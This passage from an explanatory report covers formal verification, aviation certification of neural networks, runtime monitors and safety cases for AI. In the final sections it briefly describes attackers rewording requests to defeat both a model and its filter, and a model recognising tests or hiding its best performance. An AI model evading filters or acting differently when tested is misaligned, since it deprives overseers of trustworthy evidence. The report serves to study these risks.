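Heuristic arguments are meant to avoid that problem by giving up certainty. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) of the Alignment Research Center set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. A heuristic argument gives an estimate that assumes quantities are unrelated, and the estimate changes if someone points out a connection. For the 100 irregularities, it would give a total effect of about 1 instead of 10.

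The logical formulas described earlier are another example. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and 600 conditions, each involving three variables and failing for one in eight assignments. Proving that no assignment satisfies every condition might take an enormous search. Treating the conditions as independent gives an expected number of satisfying assignments of 2^100 × (7/8)^600, or about 0.00002, so there is probably none. If many conditions turn out to overlap, the estimate has to change.

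The Alignment Research Center's methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs, described earlier, apply this idea to networks. A heuristic estimate can be useful where every proof is vacuous, but its error has no guaranteed limit. The safety concern is that a network's small errors could add up on a few inputs, in which case an estimate that assumes independence would understate the risk.

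### What researchers have proved about language models

The competition's text benchmark is far from verifying a chatbot. A separate language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which a classifier with about 4,000 weights takes as input. One version of the classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and another recognises medical queries. For each sentence, the designers generated typing errors and rewordings, and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier must determine whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The winning verifier proved that it does for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs don't cover rewordings that fall outside the boxes or the language model that produced the numbers, and a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence.

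In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied verification to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. They asked whether an attention head (a component that selects which earlier words to use) keeps selecting the same word when the numbers representing the input change slightly. They tested two heads in the first layer that earlier researchers had found to identify repeated names. On 60 sentences, they could certify one head every time for changes of up to 0.0005, but the other in only 1.7 percent of cases. At 0.002, they could certify neither.

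Even the largest of these changes is only a few percent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified regions contain no other sentence. The result shows how stable a mechanism is but doesn't show how the model responds to a rephrased request. The guarantees are weaker after the first layer, because the method estimates part of the error for later layers and the final output by sampling, then multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. A formula that avoids sampling is available, but it is looser. An attack found no counterexample, which is reassuring but not a proof.

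Another group of methods fixes one prompt and examines the possible responses. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response satisfies a property that a program can check. It builds a tree of possible responses and adds up the probabilities of those that pass and those that fail. If 90 percent of the probability is known to pass and 4 percent is known to fail, the other 6 percent is undecided, so the true probability of passing is between 90 and 96 percent. Exploring more responses narrows this range, and the range is valid whenever the user stops.

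This is a guarantee about a language model, but ruling out rare failures takes a lot of computation. To show that a failure has a probability below one in a million, the search must classify responses that account for all but a millionth of the total probability. If the most likely next token has a probability of 90 percent at each step, the 100-token response made of those tokens has a probability of only about 0.003 percent, and the rest is spread over an enormous number of alternatives. The search is practical only if the program can classify most responses from their first few tokens. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) keeps the search small by limiting the length of the response and following only the most likely tokens, so it leaves out the unlikely responses where rare failures would occur.

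Guarantees can be easier to prove for a filter placed around the model. Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, a defence against attacks that add a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. The filter checks the full prompt, then checks it again with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to a fixed limit. If the added string is within the limit, one of these versions is the original request, so the filter catches the attacked request whenever it would have caught the original. This extends a measured detection rate to attacks that nobody has tested, without any analysis of the network. But someone still has to measure how well the filter recognises ordinary harmful requests, and the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that reword the request.

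These results from 2025 and 2026 cover only tiny numerical changes or the responses to a single prompt. None of them proves that a large language model will refuse harmful requests in general. More computing power alone would not make such a proof possible, because nobody has written the precise definition of a harmful request that a verifier would need.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to make such definitions part of AI development. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

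The verifier can check a network's output without analyzing the network itself. A company could let an untrusted AI system propose a plan for a power grid and carry it out only if a verifier proves that no line will overload. Checking one plan is usually easier than proving that every plan the network could propose is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker certificates than a full proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

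Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. Engineers can estimate how likely a drone is to crash, usually from past experience, but that estimate is not a guarantee. He argued that the most serious threats are also the hardest to model. Proving that a newly designed molecule is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body and data about the people exposed to it. Users also can't check such a proof as easily as one about software, because someone has to inspect the physical system to confirm that it matches the description.

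The specification has a similar weakness. Engineers can measure whether a power line stays below a certain load, but a rule against harming people requires defining harm in terms of the world model's variables. The AI system may then find actions that cause harm but that the definition doesn't count as harmful.

Defenders of the framework reply that every branch of engineering already calculates with models of the physical world. These models form layers. Chip designers, for instance, reason about ones and zeros because the physical circuit underneath reliably behaves that way. The defenders add that how accurate a model must be depends on the opponent. Rough models may be enough against ordinary people, but a powerful AI system would look for errors in the model, so the defenders want much more detailed models and expect AI to help build them.

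Their own example of such an error is Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. By repeatedly reading certain memory cells, an attacker can change bits in neighbouring cells, which should be impossible under the digital model. Defenders see this as a reason to extend proofs down to the electrical layer. The example supports Dickson equally well, because a correct proof about the software would not have prevented the attack, and engineers could add the missing physics only after someone had discovered it.

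The framework is most convincing where the important effects pass through a narrow, measurable channel, as with computer code, power grids or the advisories of ACAS Xu. It is much less convincing for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because the world model would have to describe what those people do with the assistant's answers.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about smaller systems, such as the networks in self-driving cars. It argues that an absolute guarantee against failure is infeasible in practice for three main reasons: the surroundings are open and changing, developers have examples instead of a specification, and verifiers cannot handle large networks. Faster verifiers have since weakened the last reason, but not the other two. The paper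 puts the limit for bound-based methods at about 10,000 hidden units, whereas the 2026 winner settled all 18 cases for VGGNet16, which has millions.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a statistical guarantee instead, that the error rate is at most ε with confidence of more than 1 − δ, written P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ. It would apply to a network together with a run-time monitor, a separate program that rejects inputs unlike those the network has handled correctly. They expect to derive it from two simpler guarantees, one for how often the monitor is wrong about an input and one for how often an input falls outside the known cases, but they leave combining them to future work. Both would be based on samples from the conditions of use, so a later distribution shift could invalidate the overall guarantee.

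## What do certifiers accept in place of a guarantee?

Regulators already approve complex systems that neither proof nor testing can show to be safe. Aviation is a useful example because its European regulator has asked developers for quantified evidence that a neural network generalises. Testing can't show that software meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, so certifiers examine how the developer specified, built and checked the software instead of asking for a measured failure rate.

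### Tracing code to requirements

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Developers of Level A software must meet 71 objectives.

Many of the objectives concern tracing. The developer breaks each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can implement them, and records which code implements which requirement. Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up, three tests are enough: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with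 the gear down. If some code never runs during the tests, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't include.

Certifiers extrapolate to untested inputs because the developer has accounted for every line of code. No theorem shows that meeting the standard's 71 objectives keeps failures to one in a billion hours, and confidence in the standard rests largely on the good record of software built this way. Tracing code to requirements also offers little protection when a requirement is wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor largely followed its specification, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

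A certifier learns very little about a neural network from tracing. Its code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and a few inputs can exercise all of it. An engineer can trace those loops to requirements, but no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.037 and not 0.041. A digit reader that mistakes every 1 for a 7 could pass the same code checks as a good one. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly notes that breaking down requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and training.

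### Requirements for data

EASA worked on a replacement with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on neural networks. Their first joint study, published in 2020, covered a camera system that guides landings, and the second covered one that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second study and summarises the first.

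Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. The studies insert a second V for learning, which turns the diagram into a W. The developer collects and labels data according to the requirements, chooses a training method, trains the network and evaluates it on a test set. The developer then installs the network on the aircraft's computer and checks that it still performs as measured, because changing the hardware or compressing the network can change its outputs. An independent check confirms that the data met the requirements and that the developer used the data correctly.

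Those data requirements start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is approved to operate. For a landing camera, the ODD might specify daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres and a range of approach angles. The data should cover the whole domain (completeness) and reflect how often each condition occurs (representativeness).

Completeness is hard to achieve even for a modest domain. Six conditions with five bands each give 5^6 = 15,625 combinations, so 100,000 images average only about six per combination. The calculation also leaves out any unlisted condition, such as snow covering the runway markings.

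The first study examined generalisation bounds and how such guarantees could support a safety assessment. Cima and colleagues add that a guarantee for unseen data requires checking that inputs in flight fit the distribution identified during development. The statistical theory assumes this fit, so engineers have to monitor it.

### The search for a generalisation guarantee

Objective LM-04 in EASA's guidance is to provide "quantifiable generalisation guarantees", and LM-14 is to verify the expected bounds on test data. The EU funded the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) with €1.475 million from 2022 to 2024 to find practical ways of meeting such objectives. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the formal methods company Numalis.

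Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues found in the *MLEAP Final Report* that bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. According to the slides for the MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024), bounds calculated before training were vacuous for overparameterised networks. Bounds calculated after training were tighter, but still too loose to give useful assurance for deep networks. EASA concluded on the same slides that the methods tried on simple problems had not produced satisfactory bounds and that researchers should investigate other methods. It also called generalisation a key enabler for using AI in more critical functions.

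This agrees with the generally loose bounds for large networks described earlier. The good results for small networks are less useful than they look, because developers can check small networks in other ways. For example, one of MLEAP's three aviation applications was ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose experimental networks verifiers have analysed. The networks had to reproduce a reference table of about 600 million entries, and a computer can check their answers against every entry. They performed well but missed the target of 100 percent agreement.

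The other two applications had problems that no bound could have fixed. A speech recogniser for air traffic control was meant to get at most 10 percent of words wrong. Airbus's model did very well on Airbus recordings, which came from a few French airports, but poorly on recordings from elsewhere in Europe. An aircraft inspection system was meant to be 95 percent accurate, but achieved 41 percent for lightning damage and 62 percent for dents. The consortium blamed a shortage of images, especially of lightning strikes.

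Galibert and colleagues also looked for ways to measure whether data are complete and representative. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties, but no method they tried could isolate even some of them. All the results needed expert interpretation. A developer can therefore convince an auditor that people examined the data carefully without measuring how well the data cover the ODD.

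Formal methods worked on a small scale. For a network that recognises craters, one method proved that the answer was stable for 92 percent of 1,312 images when every pixel could change by 1 unit, but for only 12 percent at 2 units. The MLEAP consortium could not tell whether the network was that fragile or the method was too imprecise.

The project recommended combining several kinds of evidence, including statistical tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction. This is reasonable engineering advice, but the evidence does not provide the guarantee EASA asked for. Conformal prediction, for instance, gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, but it normally requires calibration data that resemble the inputs in use, so it cannot show that the ODD is complete.

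### Rules still in preparation

EASA distinguishes four levels of AI. Level 0 automates information gathering with no link to decisions. Level 1 assists people. Level 2 cooperates with them and may act automatically under their oversight. Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. One finalist in a contest for AI projects at EASA's September 2026 conference was a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options while the pilot makes the decision. This fits Level 1.

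In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. They contain detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA links to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it does not cover Level 3. According to Aerospace Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal will apply this framework to individual areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them.

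EASA's guidance covers more than its proposed rules. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its latest concept paper, which adds Level 3 and two techniques, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules) (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. A concept paper is not binding, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA doesn't specify which tools or processes developers should use to meet its objectives.

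The industry standard that could fill this gap is also late. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing ARP6983/ED-324, on developing and assuring aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. In its 2024 slides, EASA expected the standard in early 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) later aimed for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning is targeted for June 2027.

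Regulators can use special conditions, which are extra requirements for novel features, until general rules exist. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* takes this approach on the grounds that the current specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

### Designing a system that relies less on the network

Certifiers approve a complete system, so engineers can design it to reduce what they need to know about the network inside. A narrow operational design domain (ODD) excludes inputs the network would handle badly. Checking every output can remove even more uncertainty. EASA's paper for Asian and Pacific authorities says an AI tool may not need its own approval if people or other tools fully and independently verify its output.

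A simple backup can serve the same purpose during flight. In the Simplex design, a complex controller, such as a neural network, flies the aircraft while a monitor tracks its position, speed and attitude. A simple, verified controller takes over if the aircraft approaches the edge of the region from which that controller can recover. The proof covers only the monitor, the backup and the physics of the aircraft, so it holds whatever command the network gives. But this works only if the monitor can measure the danger without relying on the network. If the network locates the runway, the monitor needs another source, such as satellite navigation, to detect the network's errors.

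Redundancy also depends on errors being independent. Suppose a camera network misses an aircraft in 1 percent of frames, and the system fails only after five consecutive misses. If the errors were independent, this would happen once in ten billion sequences of five frames. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so glare that hides the aircraft in one will probably hide it in the next. Even separately written programs tend to fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 versions of a program, each by a different programmer, on a million tests, and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

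Staged release lets regulators relax restrictions as evidence accumulates. In 1985, American regulators allowed twin-engine airliners to fly up to 120 minutes from the nearest suitable airport, and in 1988 they extended the limit to 180 minutes for aircraft with a good record. The record supports an extension only if the aircraft stay much the same and the new routes resemble the old ones. Retraining a neural network would weaken its earlier record as evidence, because networks trained in the same way can behave differently outside the tested conditions.

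### A monitor that catches 99 percent of failures

Suppose a network fails on 100 of every million inputs, and a monitor catches 99 percent of these failures and hands control to a backup that always works. One failure per million inputs then goes uncaught.

This result is correct if 99 percent is the share of the network's real failures that the monitor catches in use. Because real failures are scarce, developers often measure something else, such as the share of artificial faults the monitor catches. The measured figure may be too high if the monitor and the network have trouble with the same inputs. Except in the last row, the table assumes the monitor misses half of the network's failures in glare and 1 percent of the others.

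| Network failures | Share the monitor misses | Uncaught failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None in glare | 1% | 1 |
| 10% in glare | 5.9% | 5.9 |
| 50% in glare | 25.5% | 25.5 |
| Monitor misses every one | 100% | 100 |

In the last case, the monitor adds no protection, even though it might catch 99 percent of the artificial faults. Shared failures are likely if both components use the same camera or learned from the same data.

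The assumption of independence also determines how much testing the monitor saves. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 inputs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the network fails less than once in 10,000. Catching 300 out of 300 artificial faults shows with the same confidence that the monitor misses less than 1 percent of such faults. Multiplying the two bounds appears to give a rate below one uncaught failure in a million. Without independence, the developer has to test the monitor on real failures, and collecting 300 of them at one failure per 10,000 inputs takes about 3 million inputs. Testing the complete system directly for a rate below one in a million would take the same number. The monitor still makes the system safer, but it reduces the testing needed to support the claim only if the developer can justify treating the artificial faults as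 a fair sample of real failures.

The monitor can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly rejects 1 percent of good inputs, it raises about 100 of them for each real failure, so the backup must be safe to use that often. If the backup is a pilot, the pilot may learn to ignore the monitor. EASA warns that people can trust a system too much or too little, and that adding a human is not enough. Stanovsky and colleagues' call for mandatory human oversight faces the same difficulty.

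### When the domain is open

A general-purpose language model has no ODD in this sense. Its developer can prohibit some uses but can't list the conditions under which people will use it, so nobody can check whether the test data cover them. Monitors also face a harder task, because a person who wants dangerous instructions can keep rewording a request until both the model and its filter fail, whereas glare doesn't adapt to defeat a camera and its monitor. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the filter's miss rate, both measured on random tests, gives little indication of how likely such a search is to succeed. A filter built from a similar language model may also fail on the same inputs as the main model.

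Chatbots have one advantage over aircraft because refusing to answer is usually a safe backup. Stopping is often safe for an agent too, although it may leave a money transfer or a change to a computer system half finished. Developers can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did when it restored limited internal access to its long-running agent. Each stage provides evidence about its own tasks and users, but the next may bring different tasks and more determined attackers.

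A company can narrow a model's domain by restricting what it uses the model for. If an assistant only extracts part numbers from maintenance records, the company can sample its inputs and use another program to check its answers against a catalogue. The evidence then supports using the model for that task, but not in general.

### Safety cases

Where no standard list of objectives exists, developers can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, and British regulators also use them for nuclear plants and railways.

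A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. For a landing camera, the main claim might be that the system is safe for daytime approaches at 20 listed airports. One part of the argument would use test results to put an upper bound on the network's error rate in those conditions. Others would show that the monitor detects conditions outside the ODD and that the pilot has time to take over. EASA intends the generalisation guarantees of LM-04 to support this kind of argument. A safety case makes gaps easier to find, because a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind each claim, but the structure itself adds no evidence.

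*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments that developers could make for advanced AI: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, that it is trustworthy despite being capable of causing one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the closest to ordinary testing, since a model that fails at every step of a dangerous task probably can't complete it. But this argument depends on testers getting the model's best performance, and it no longer applies once the model becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. The argument from trustworthiness has to extend from observed behaviour to untested situations, and a model that recognises tests undermines it.

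Safety engineers disagree about how much confidence these arguments deserve. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence, when they should look for ways it could be unsafe. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case, but in 2006 one of the planes caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

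There is also no accepted way to turn an argument into a probability. If a case depends on ten claims and the assessor is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 60 percent if the claims are independent. Without that assumption, it could be from 50 to 95 percent. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that the methods could give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

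Doubt about a safety argument can also matter more than the failure rate the argument supports. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent confident that a system fails on at most one input in a million. If the assessor can say nothing about the remaining 1 percent, the system might fail every time there, so the overall probability of failure could be as high as about 1 percent. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used this reasoning to show how much confidence a modest claim requires. An assessor who believes the failure probability is below one in 10,000 must be 99.91 percent sure of that to claim a probability of one in 1,000.

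Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in a safety case for the claim that a frontier AI model could not give meaningful help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, although the attempt helped them improve the argument. Numbers are easiest to defend for claims that rest on samples, such as an error rate within a fixed ODD. For claims such as "the testers found the model's best performance", the number mainly reflects an expert's judgement.
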